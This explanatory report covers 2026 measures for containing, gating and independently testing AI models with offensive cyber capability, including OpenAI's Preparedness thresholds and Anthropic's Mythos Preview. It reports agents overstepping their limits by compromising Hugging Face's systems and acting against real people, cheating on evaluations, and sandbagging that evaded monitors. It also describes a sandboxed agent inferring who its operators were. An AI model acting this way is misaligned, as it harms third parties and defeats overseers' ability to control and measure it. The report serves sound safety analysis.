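# Containment, restricted access and third-party verification for AI models with offensive cyber capability

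## The problem and the three responses

Containment, restricted access and third-party verification are the main measures that AI developers and governments took in 2026 to limit the harm from models with offensive cyber capability, meaning the ability to break into computer systems. The need for them was new. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, still recorded the company's finding that its best models could not pose severe cybersecurity risks, even without safeguards. A year later, Anthropic kept its Claude Mythos Preview from general release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) then placed the company's model Astra at Critical, the highest level of cyber capability that its policy defines.

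### Flaws, exploits and attacks

A vulnerability is a flaw in a computer system that an attacker can use. It may be in the system's design, code or configuration, and almost all software could have one because almost all software contains mistakes. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability to make the system do something its owner forbids. Developing one takes skill and often a lot of time. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about, so called because they have had zero days to fix it. Because no fix exists, a zero-day exploit can work even against an organisation that keeps all its software up to date.

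A single exploit rarely gets an attacker to their target, because most company networks consist of many machines with different permissions. An intruder who has entered one machine still has to find out what else is on the network, gain further access and move to other machines. Testers study this on a cyber range, a simulated network where attacks affect no real systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a range named "The Last Ones". *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the task as taking sensitive data from a protected internal database, in 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that this would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. To complete the range, a model has to follow a plan and recover from dead ends over a long task, which is a different skill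 from finding a single bug. The range is still easier than a real intrusion because, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the simulated network is small and undefended, and the attacker starts with access to part of it.

Defenders need the same skills, because someone has to find an unknown flaw before it can be repaired, and a working exploit is often the best proof that a flaw is serious. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) treats the ability to find vulnerabilities in code as dual-use. Palo Alto Networks, a security company with early access to models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, is one example of the benefit. The trade publication CyberScoop reported that the company issued advisories covering 26 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, when fewer than five is normal for a month. Some of that increase may have come from an unusually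 thorough search rather than from the models. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that attackers increasingly use AI to discover and exploit flaws, and it advises organisations that search their own code with AI to have experienced people check the results. The two sides do not gain equally from a discovery, because an attacker needs only one unpatched system, while a defender has to write a fix and then wait for everyone to install it.

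### Two routes to harm

OpenAI distinguishes two ways in which a model with these skills could cause severe harm. The first is misuse, in which a person with bad intentions gets the model to develop an exploit or carry out an attack. That person may be a customer who persuades the model to do something it would normally refuse, or a thief who has copied its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The second is unauthorised action, in which a model working on a legitimate task takes a step that nobody allowed, such as breaking into a neighbouring system to help it finish the task.

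Both OpenAI and AISI have seen unauthorised action in their own tests. OpenAI reports that during a cyber evaluation, agents (models that use tools to work through long tasks) compromised the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations.

The distinction matters because the two dangers begin at different times. Customers can misuse a model only once they have access to it. Unauthorised action is possible as soon as a model can act, and a model acts constantly during development. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks repeatedly, and training reinforces whatever led to a good score, including a forbidden shortcut if the scoring program accepts the result. Such shortcuts are common. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all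 of its cyber capability evaluations. A cyber exercise also gives the model tools, a target and a reason to look for weaknesses, and the computers running the exercise may have weaknesses of their own.

Developers protect a released model with several layers of safeguards. OpenAI lists training to refuse harmful requests, classifiers (programs that screen for abuse while the model runs) and detection of abuse after the fact. Testers who want to measure the most a model can do have to switch such safeguards off, because a model may refuse a task that it is able to do. AISI did so in the tests described in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The version of a model inside a laboratory is therefore often less restricted than any version the public will use, and it may run close to the developer's own infrastructure. OpenAI also warns in its policy that a model that could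 get around isolation and monitoring might compromise the company's ability to track every other risk.

### Containment, gating and verification

Containment means limits on what a model can reach while its developer trains it, tests it or uses it internally. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announces a fairly representative set of measures: isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, encryption and stronger protection of the weights, and monitors that read the model's reasoning and can trigger an interruption. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Most of these measures address unauthorised action, but protecting the weights addresses misuse, since a thief who has them can run the model without the developer's controls.

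Complete isolation is hard to achieve. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment with an open-source agent in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, on its own research platform. The agent did not escape, but it identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research there, despite the institute's initial measures to prevent such leaks.

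Capability gating means releasing a model while keeping its most dangerous abilities for vetted users. OpenAI planned a general release of Astra in which the model would refuse advanced security work. A small group of testers would get fuller access, as would more defenders later through the Daybreak Blue programme. Anthropic also gives selected partners access through Project Glasswing, which Palo Alto Networks used to test Mythos. Gating addresses misuse at the point of release, but it does little about unauthorised action, because a model can exceed its authority while working for an honest, vetted customer. OpenAI therefore added monitors to the released product that stop a task when the model appears to go beyond what it was authorised to do.

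Gating hinders some legitimate users, including defenders. A request to find a flaw looks much the same whoever sends it, so a filter strict enough to stop attackers will also stop some people trying to protect their own systems. OpenAI expected its safeguards to create more friction at launch than it intended in the long run, and warned that they might interrupt work with no direct connection to security.

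In third-party verification, a body that the developer does not control checks the developer's claims about a model's capability or safeguards. Some of these bodies belong to governments, such as AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Others are private companies, such as Irregular, which produced *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The UK government describes the purpose as working with developers to find and fix weaknesses before a system is widely used. By December 2025 AISI had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, but some were harder to break than others. For certain kinds of malicious request, one model took its experts 40 times as much effort to break as another released six months apart from it.

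Verification can help with both routes to harm, since outsiders can try to break the filters against misuse and observe what a model does when it has an opportunity to misbehave. It prevents harm only if the developer acts on the findings. It also means that models run with their safeguards off in more places, as AISI's own incident shows. OpenAI promised to send its outside testers recommended security controls for the riskier evaluations.

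| Response | Misuse by a person | Unauthorised action by the model | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Guards against theft of the weights | Main purpose | Training, internal use, testing |
| Capability gating | Main purpose | Little effect | Release |
| Third-party verification | Tests capability and misuse safeguards | Tests behaviour and monitoring | Mainly testing before release; can continue afterwards |

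### If a threshold, then a safeguard

Developers use safety frameworks to decide when such measures are required. In these frameworks, they promise that if a model reaches a stated level of ability, they will have a stated safeguard in place before going further. Anthropic and Meta have published frameworks, and OpenAI credits both as influences on its own.

OpenAI works backwards from severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It identifies how an AI capability could lead to such harm and sets the capability threshold at which the risk would rise significantly. Its staff then build or adopt evaluations to indicate when a model may have reached that threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation,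 and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

OpenAI's framework has two levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. At High, OpenAI requires security controls during development, safeguards against misuse before it offers the model to outsiders, and safeguards against a misaligned model (one that pursues ends its developer did not intend) before large-scale use inside the company. At Critical, it requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The earlier deadline makes sense because a developer can deal with misuse by customers just before launch, but by then a model capable of serious attacks may have spent months in training and internal use, where it could do harm if misaligned.

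The scheme is attractive because the developer commits to a threshold before it knows which model will cross it. Once a model is finished and customers are waiting for it, the developer has a reason to decide that the model has not crossed the threshold.

Passing a test proves that a model has an ability, but a model may fail only because the tester gave it too little to work with. Elicitation is testers' term for the effort, tools and budget used to bring out a model's best performance. Part of the budget is the number of tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. AISI found that no model it tested could complete The Last Ones on fewer than 30 million tokens, and that models solved about 8 percent of its shorter cyber tasks only with 10 million or more. A tester who stopped earlier would have wrongly concluded that no model could carry out these attacks.

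On 7 August 2026, OpenAI tightened its containment because it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It announced 25 days later that the model had. Tightening containment while still unsure was the cautious reading of OpenAI's own rule, and the decision was OpenAI's to make. Under the framework, the company writes the threshold, runs the evaluations and judges the result, and outsiders have an advisory role.

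### The pace of change

AISI tracks progress by the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete unaided, measured by the time a human expert would need. In December 2025 AISI reported that the length of tasks models complete half the time had grown from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. Two models from spring 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then went well beyond both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. The test set was also becoming too easy, since it held only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. In a newer AISI analysis, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million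 tokens per task made the trend for models of the past year about 60 percent steeper, which would shorten the doubling time by more than a third.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, at the end of 2026. AISI had expected the range to defeat every model released that year. The institute sees "currently no evidence" that the acceleration will slow, according to the Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It is less certain how much of this carries over to real networks. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautions that the result does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable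 security team.

Rapid progress limits how long any of the three responses can remain effective. A test result can become outdated even when the model keeps its name. AISI reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed a cyber range that no model had solved before. Restricting access works only while the developer controls the model. AISI points out that once someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model, users can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. In mid-2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the current gap holds, restricting the strongest closed models gives defenders about half a year to find and repair flaws before anyone can download a comparably capable model for free.

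## How cyber thresholds are written, and what it takes to rule one out

OpenAI's April 2025 wording defines each of its two cyber levels in a single sentence, so classifying a model depends heavily on how people interpret those sentences. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automatically finding and exploiting "operationally relevant" flaws. OpenAI presumably means flaws that would be useful in a real attack.

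A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that the model, equipped with tools and working "without human intervention", can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working exploits of "all severity levels". The second is that the model can plan and carry out a complete attack on hardened targets by "novel" means when a user gives it only a broad goal.

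High capability is meant to cover models that make familiar attacks more frequent, and Critical capability those that create a threat with no ready precedent. The line between them is less clear than these definitions suggest. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* counts models that can develop working remote zero-day exploits as High, so finding one zero-day does not by itself make a model Critical. The levels differ in how many systems the model can break, how well protected those systems are, and how much help the model needs.

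### From the 2023 beta to the 2025 version

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of the framework, a beta, with four levels from low to critical. A model was Critical if it could develop zero-day exploits "across all software projects". No model could literally meet that condition, since a single program that resisted it would disprove the claim. The 2025 version replaced "all software projects" with "many hardened real-world critical systems", which makes Critical easier to reach, though it is hard to say by how much. OpenAI left the other route to Critical unchanged.

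The beta also had a medium level, for models that make human attackers more productive, for example by more than halving the time an operator needs for a key task. OpenAI dropped the medium and low levels in 2025 because neither had affected its decisions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the new version, argues that this leaves a gap, because models may give human attackers an enormous boost before they automate anything. It also calls the High threshold vague and the Critical threshold extremely high. OpenAI could reply that its definition of High mentions automation only as an example of removing bottlenecks, but assessors would then have very little to measure.

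Under the beta, OpenAI scored each model twice, without safeguards and with them, and could release only models whose score with safeguards was medium or below. Under the 2025 version, staff instead rate the model's capability in one report and assess the safeguards in another. This is an improvement, because a model that refuses to take a test may still help an attacker who is patient enough to get round the refusal.

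OpenAI's 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework weakened the requirements for outside checks, although *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revision as bringing stronger requirements. The beta promised that qualified third parties would audit the evaluations, and that OpenAI would retest whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled. In the 2025 version, third parties evaluate a model if OpenAI thinks the release warrants it and such testing is "available and feasible". The 2025 version also drops the fixed trigger for retesting. OpenAI tests before each release that the framework covers, and during development at a checkpoint it chooses if it expects severe risk before release.

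Since August 2026, OpenAI has changed its safety practices more than the text of its framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would change the framework to cover training as well as deployment, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described as a rewrite. In late September the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from internal use to release, but it does not announce new definitions of High and Critical. The April 2025 definitions therefore appear to remain in force. OpenAI wrote in that version that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but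 it later rated Astra Critical under the old wording.

In between, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which explains how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union. Its highest cyber tier repeats the Critical definition almost word for word, but its definition of severe harm starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, compared with thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI had derived its cyber threshold from an amount of expected harm, we would expect the second document to set a lower one. The nearly identical wording suggests that the threshold describes a recognisable kind of ability rather than a calculated amount of risk.

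### What Critical requires before release

OpenAI must have safeguards in place while developing a model that reaches Critical, and must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The requirement for additional safeguards also covers models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical.

OpenAI had no standard for Critical models when it wrote the halt rule, and the appendix on safeguards gives examples only for High. As written, the rule would stop development of the first Critical model until OpenAI wrote that standard. The framework does not require the company to publish the standard or have an outsider approve it, so a halt that looks strict could end within hours if the document were ready.

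OpenAI also does not define "further development". The beta version was clearer, explicitly allowing work that makes a model safer to continue. It also required dependable evidence that a model would not begin Critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly told it to. The 2025 version asks more generally for an approach that is robust to both malicious people and misaligned models. When Astra approached the threshold, OpenAI paused the work that did not meet its new controls and let the rest continue. One can read this as a partial halt that fell short of the rule or, if the new controls were the standard, as compliance with it.

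The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

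The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little when attackers can use an equally capable model elsewhere. This is fairly convincing for misuse. It is much less convincing for unauthorised action, because a competitor's careless release does not make OpenAI's model any safer to train on OpenAI's own computers. The clause does not distinguish between these two risks. It also does not prevent safeguards from weakening gradually. If two developers each stay slightly more careful than the least careful company in the field, both can end up with much weaker safeguards than they started with.

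### Who decides, and who can overrule

The Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews the evidence, has limited independence from OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and also appoints its chair, who settles any disagreement inside the group. Leadership makes every final decision, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. It can decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster".

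Only the board can overrule leadership, by reversing a decision or ordering a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee may review decisions and demand reports. Under the beta version, the board also received the relevant documents automatically and a monthly report from the Preparedness team, which ran the evaluations. The 2025 version includes neither. Employees can report suspected violations and request a summary of the test results, but no outside body has a vote.

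Ruling out a threshold depends as much on the people who produce the evidence as on those who judge it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, a few weeks before the Astra assessment. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Before 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy named cyber operations as an ability to investigate but set no formal threshold for it. Such a policy allows a developer to hold a model back but does not commit it to doing so. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Anthropic's February 2026 update rolled back a pledge to pause the training of models it could not control. Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world might end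 up less safe. OpenAI's clause on competitors comes from the same worry, but OpenAI has to confirm what the competitor has done before using the clause.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a formal cyber threshold defined by harm rather than technique. A model reaches it if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google then calls for stronger security around the weights and, before general release, a reviewed argument that the safeguards are adequate. The threshold covers a model that never works alone but makes human attackers far more effective, which OpenAI's emphasis on automation may miss. However, assessors cannot observe expected harm in a test, so they have to estimate how many attackers would use the model and what they would do with it.

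### One test result, two ratings

OpenAI's definition of Critical has the advantage of describing things a tester could observe, but two careful people could still disagree about the same results. Suppose testers give a model 12 well-protected software products. The model finds a severe, previously unknown flaw in each of four products (a browser, an operating system, a router and a hospital records program) and writes a working exploit for each flaw. The testers chose the products, supplied the tools and restarted the model twice when it stalled.

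| Wording | Why one assessor says Critical | Why another says High |
|---|---|---|
| "many" | Each product runs on a huge number of machines | Four out of 12 is a minority |
| "hardened" | Every product had current fixes | No security team was watching for an attack |
| "critical systems" | Hospitals and power companies depend on browsers and operating systems | Only systems such as industrial controls count |
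| "all severity levels" | The model managed the most severe flaws, so it could manage lesser ones | The model produced exploits at one level only |
| "without human intervention" | Nobody helped to find or exploit the flaws | People picked the targets and restarted the model |

The two assessors agree on all the facts and differ only on what the threshold's wording means, so more testing of the same kind would not resolve their disagreement. Some of the stricter readings are strained. It would be odd, for example, to rate a model as less dangerous because it produced only severe exploits. But the disagreement over "hardened" is serious, because a product in a laboratory, however well patched, is an easier target than the same product inside an organisation that monitors its network.

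The definition also leaves out a success rate. A model that breaks a system once in a thousand attempts "can" do it in one sense, but whether this matters depends on how much a thousand attempts cost. The word "novel" in the other route to Critical is similarly ambiguous, because most new attacks combine existing techniques.

When OpenAI announced Astra's rating, it paraphrased its definition of Critical loosely, as the ability to exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". The paraphrase omits the requirement that the systems be critical and the reference to severity levels, and it seems to allow a person to guide some steps. The expert-led tests in the same announcement involved one browser and one operating system. They are strong evidence of skill, but a reader who takes "many" to mean dozens would want more evidence.

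Loose wording has some merit. The beta's standard, all software, was precise but useless, and a list of named products would go out of date as their makers repaired them. OpenAI therefore bases each rating on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including test scores. However, this makes the threshold less binding on the company, because a rule with five loosely defined terms leaves plenty of room for a convenient decision later.

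OpenAI's leaders have since proposed more quantitative limits. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a plan by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, for capability limits that all developers would share. The limits would rest mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, combined with other evaluations. A perplexity limit leaves little room for dispute over wording, but Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that laboratories would find it hard to compare perplexity values and that the measure misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Cyber capability depends heavily on such techniques, so two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in their ability to carry out attacks.

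### Why failure proves less than success

A working exploit against a hardened product shows that a model can produce one, but a failed attempt is only weak evidence that it can't, because the model might succeed on the next try. Statistics can put a limit on this uncertainty.

If a model succeeds in a single run with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest success rate still compatible with *n* failures at 95 percent confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 0.05, which is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). After 20 failures the limit is about 14 percent, so a tester cannot rule out a model that succeeds about once in seven attempts. Lowering the limit to 1 percent takes 299 runs without a success. For large *n*, the limit is approximately 3/*n*.

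Attackers can also try again, so a low success rate gives little protection if attempts are easy to repeat. The last column of the table shows the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts for a model whose true success rate equals the limit.

| Failures, with no success | Highest success rate not excluded | Chance of a success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | over 99.9% |
| 59 | 5% | 99% |
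| 299 | 1% | 63% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10% |

Testing on this scale takes a lot of compute. If a single run of a long task uses 30 million tokens, 299 runs would use about nine billion tokens to establish a 1 percent limit for that one task. Establishing the same limit for each of ten systems would take about 90 billion tokens.

The formula also overstates the strength of the evidence because it assumes that runs are independent, when runs of the same model share instructions and tools. If a missing tool makes success impossible, 299 failures provide little more evidence than one. The limit applies only to the tasks, tools and budget that the tester used, and does not extend to a different browser, a larger budget or a cleverer set-up.

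Much of the work of elicitation goes into narrowing this gap between the test and the real world. OpenAI aims to approximate everything a determined attacker could get out of a model. Its testers use the highest-capability settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds, meaning the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work. If OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, it may also fine-tune the model, training it a little more for the task in question, because an attacker could do the same. The weakness of tying fine-tuning to planned release is that a thief who steals the weights of an unreleased model can fine-tune it too.

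None of this establishes the most a model can do. Someone may invent a better scaffold a month after the test, and the model's measured ability will rise although its weights have not changed. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's ability. This is right, but it means that no test result can rule out a capability by itself.

The model may also deliberately underperform in a test, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this undetected when testers pushed it to evade the monitors. This is not evidence that Astra sandbags of its own accord, but a low score from a model that can sandbag undetected is weaker evidence of low capability than the same score from one that cannot. Under OpenAI's framework, evaluators can either find a way of testing that overcomes sandbagging, which is a research problem,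 or assume a cautious upper bound, which gives up on measuring the capability directly.

### Easy tests and safety margins

Testers can rarely prove that a model lacks an advanced skill, so they test for an easier skill that the advanced one depends on. For example, a model that cannot write exploits for publicly known flaws is unlikely to find and exploit unknown ones in a hardened system. If a model fails the easier test despite serious efforts to elicit the skill, there is good reason to think it is below the threshold. A model that passes may still lack the advanced skill, which is why the OpenAI governance framework notes that some evaluations can help rule a threshold out, but that passing them does not establish that a model has reached it.

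Once models routinely pass such a test, it can no longer help rule out a capability, and testers call it saturated. Astra, for example, scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a benchmark for developing exploits from known vulnerabilities. Tests can become saturated quickly. In capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string, the score of OpenAI's models rose from 27 percent in August 2025 to 76 percent that November.

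Contamination causes the opposite error. If a benchmark's answers were in a model's training data, its score will overstate its skill. OpenAI had this concern about ExploitBench and built a replacement from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Such flaws are useful only temporarily, because the next model's training data may include them. Developers therefore have to keep building new tests that are hard and secret, each of which takes expert time and may stay useful for only a model or two.

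One response is for developers to set an alarm below the threshold, as Google DeepMind does with its early-warning evaluations, so that they have time to prepare safeguards. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, before any formal rating. How low the alarm should be depends on how fast models improve and how often they are tested. At the doubling time of 4.7 months that AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow by a factor of about 2.4 in a six-month gap between tests. If the threshold were a 20-hour task, the alarm would have to be set at about eight hours. Even that alarm would have been too late for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which went well beyond the trend.

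The other response is to shift the burden of proof, as OpenAI did with Astra in August 2026. The company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it. Under this rule, weak testing leads to more caution instead of less. But if the model turns out to be less capable than feared, the precautions will have caused delays and used computing power unnecessarily. OpenAI delayed research that summer, and it estimates the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20 percent of the inference compute (the computing power used to run a model) that it monitors. The framework also does not specify how much evidence is enough to rule out a capability.

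When a developer can no longer rule out a dangerous capability, it needs other grounds for arguing that its model is safe. OpenAI lists several claims that could support the view that a misaligned model will not cause severe harm, and the simplest is that the model lacks the ability. Without that claim, the developer has to show that the model will not try to cause harm, that people or other programs will catch it if it does, or that it cannot reach anything important. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run, and that these documents should ideally become safety cases, the detailed arguments from evidence that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI admits that it cannot yet make safety cases as rigorous for AI, because each new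 level of capability brings behaviour that nobody has studied.

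## Claude Mythos Preview: a model kept from general release

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, it offered the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in widely used software. In its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic based this decision on what its staff had seen the model do over the previous few weeks. It cited no capability threshold, so outsiders could not tell from the announcement when Anthropic would withhold another model.

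### The evidence in April

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company described three examples that maintainers had already patched. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In the third, the model combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

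For many of the unpatched flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash of its report, a short fingerprint computed from the text. The hash reveals nothing about the contents, but once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed since April. The hash does not show that the flaw is real or serious, so outsiders could check only a small part of the claim at launch.

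Anthropic had not trained the model for hacking. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) attributes its hacking ability to better reasoning about code and greater autonomy, which also make a model useful to ordinary programmers. Anthropic therefore needed safeguards that could block dangerous uses without blocking other uses. It did not yet have them and planned to try new ones first on a less capable model.

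### Who was admitted, and on what terms

The 12 launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. IBM joined in May. In June, Anthropic announced about 150 more members in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each of which had to meet the company's requirements.

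Chinese and Russian companies could not join, because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all its models. Anthropic also did not give access to independent researchers who earn bounties by reporting flaws in other companies' software.

Partners could use the model for defensive work on their own systems and on open-source software. This included penetration testing, in which a team attacks a system with its owner's permission, so partners could also use the model's offensive skills. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

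Partners took on few public duties regarding the flaws they found. Anthropic expected them to share information and best practices with one another "to the extent they're able", and promised to publish its own report within 90 days. The announcement included no deadline for partners to fix or disclose flaws. Anthropic's policy for flaws it finds itself follows the industry convention of disclosing them 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one is ready sooner.

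Anthropic published an update on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). By then Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one release of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier release.

Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical severity. Security firms, with some help from Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6 percent were real flaws but only 62.4 percent deserved a high or critical rating.

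Maintainers had patched only 75 of the roughly 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The number was low partly because the 90-day window was still open and Anthropic's count missed some patches released without an announcement. But some maintainers were so overloaded that they asked Anthropic to slow down. Meanwhile, companies using Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, had patched over 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. The head start helped volunteer projects less than it helped companies that pay people to fix their software.

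### AISI's tests and the arrival of GPT-5.5

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* independently supported some of Anthropic's claims. Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of the institute's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

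In May, AISI reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The newer Mythos version also finished Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems. The earlier version had become stuck in the range's office network.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
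| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the true success rate. For three successes in ten, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 7 to 65 percent. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one between 3 and 6 would still occur by chance in about a quarter of such comparisons. The result on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

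Nobody defends the range, so the model also faced no penalty for setting off alerts. A real intruder has to stay unnoticed, which rules out many actions that work on the range. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 could also complete The Last Ones, so withholding Mythos Preview could delay misuse only for as long as other developers restricted comparable models too. OpenAI limited high-risk cyber uses in the public version of GPT-5.5 and offered a less restricted version to vetted security professionals.

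The public never had GPT-5.5 without its restrictions, so the absence of a catastrophe after its release is weak evidence for some sceptics' claim that Anthropic must have exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview. The uneventful release supports selling such a model with safeguards, which was also Anthropic's eventual plan, but we can infer little from it about what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview without them.

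Mythos Preview was also stronger relative to GPT-5.5 than their tie on The Last Ones suggests. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that some of the comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic gave to partners. Epoch AI estimated from about 15 cyber benchmarks that the partners' version was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was probably a few months, so withholding the model could help for roughly that long if OpenAI imposed no restrictions of its own.

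### Better at finding flaws, or only at exploiting them?

Epoch AI's benchmarks mostly measure how well a model can exploit a flaw once the flaw has been identified. There is strong evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at this than earlier models. It is much less clear that it was better at finding flaws, the skill Glasswing partners most needed.

The number of serious flaws published by the organisations that Epoch AI tracked rose after the launch, and in May it was 262 percent above the 2025 average. But partners were also searching much harder, helped by up to $100 million in credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The security start-up AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. But recognising a flaw in code that someone has already singled out is easier than finding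 it among millions of lines.

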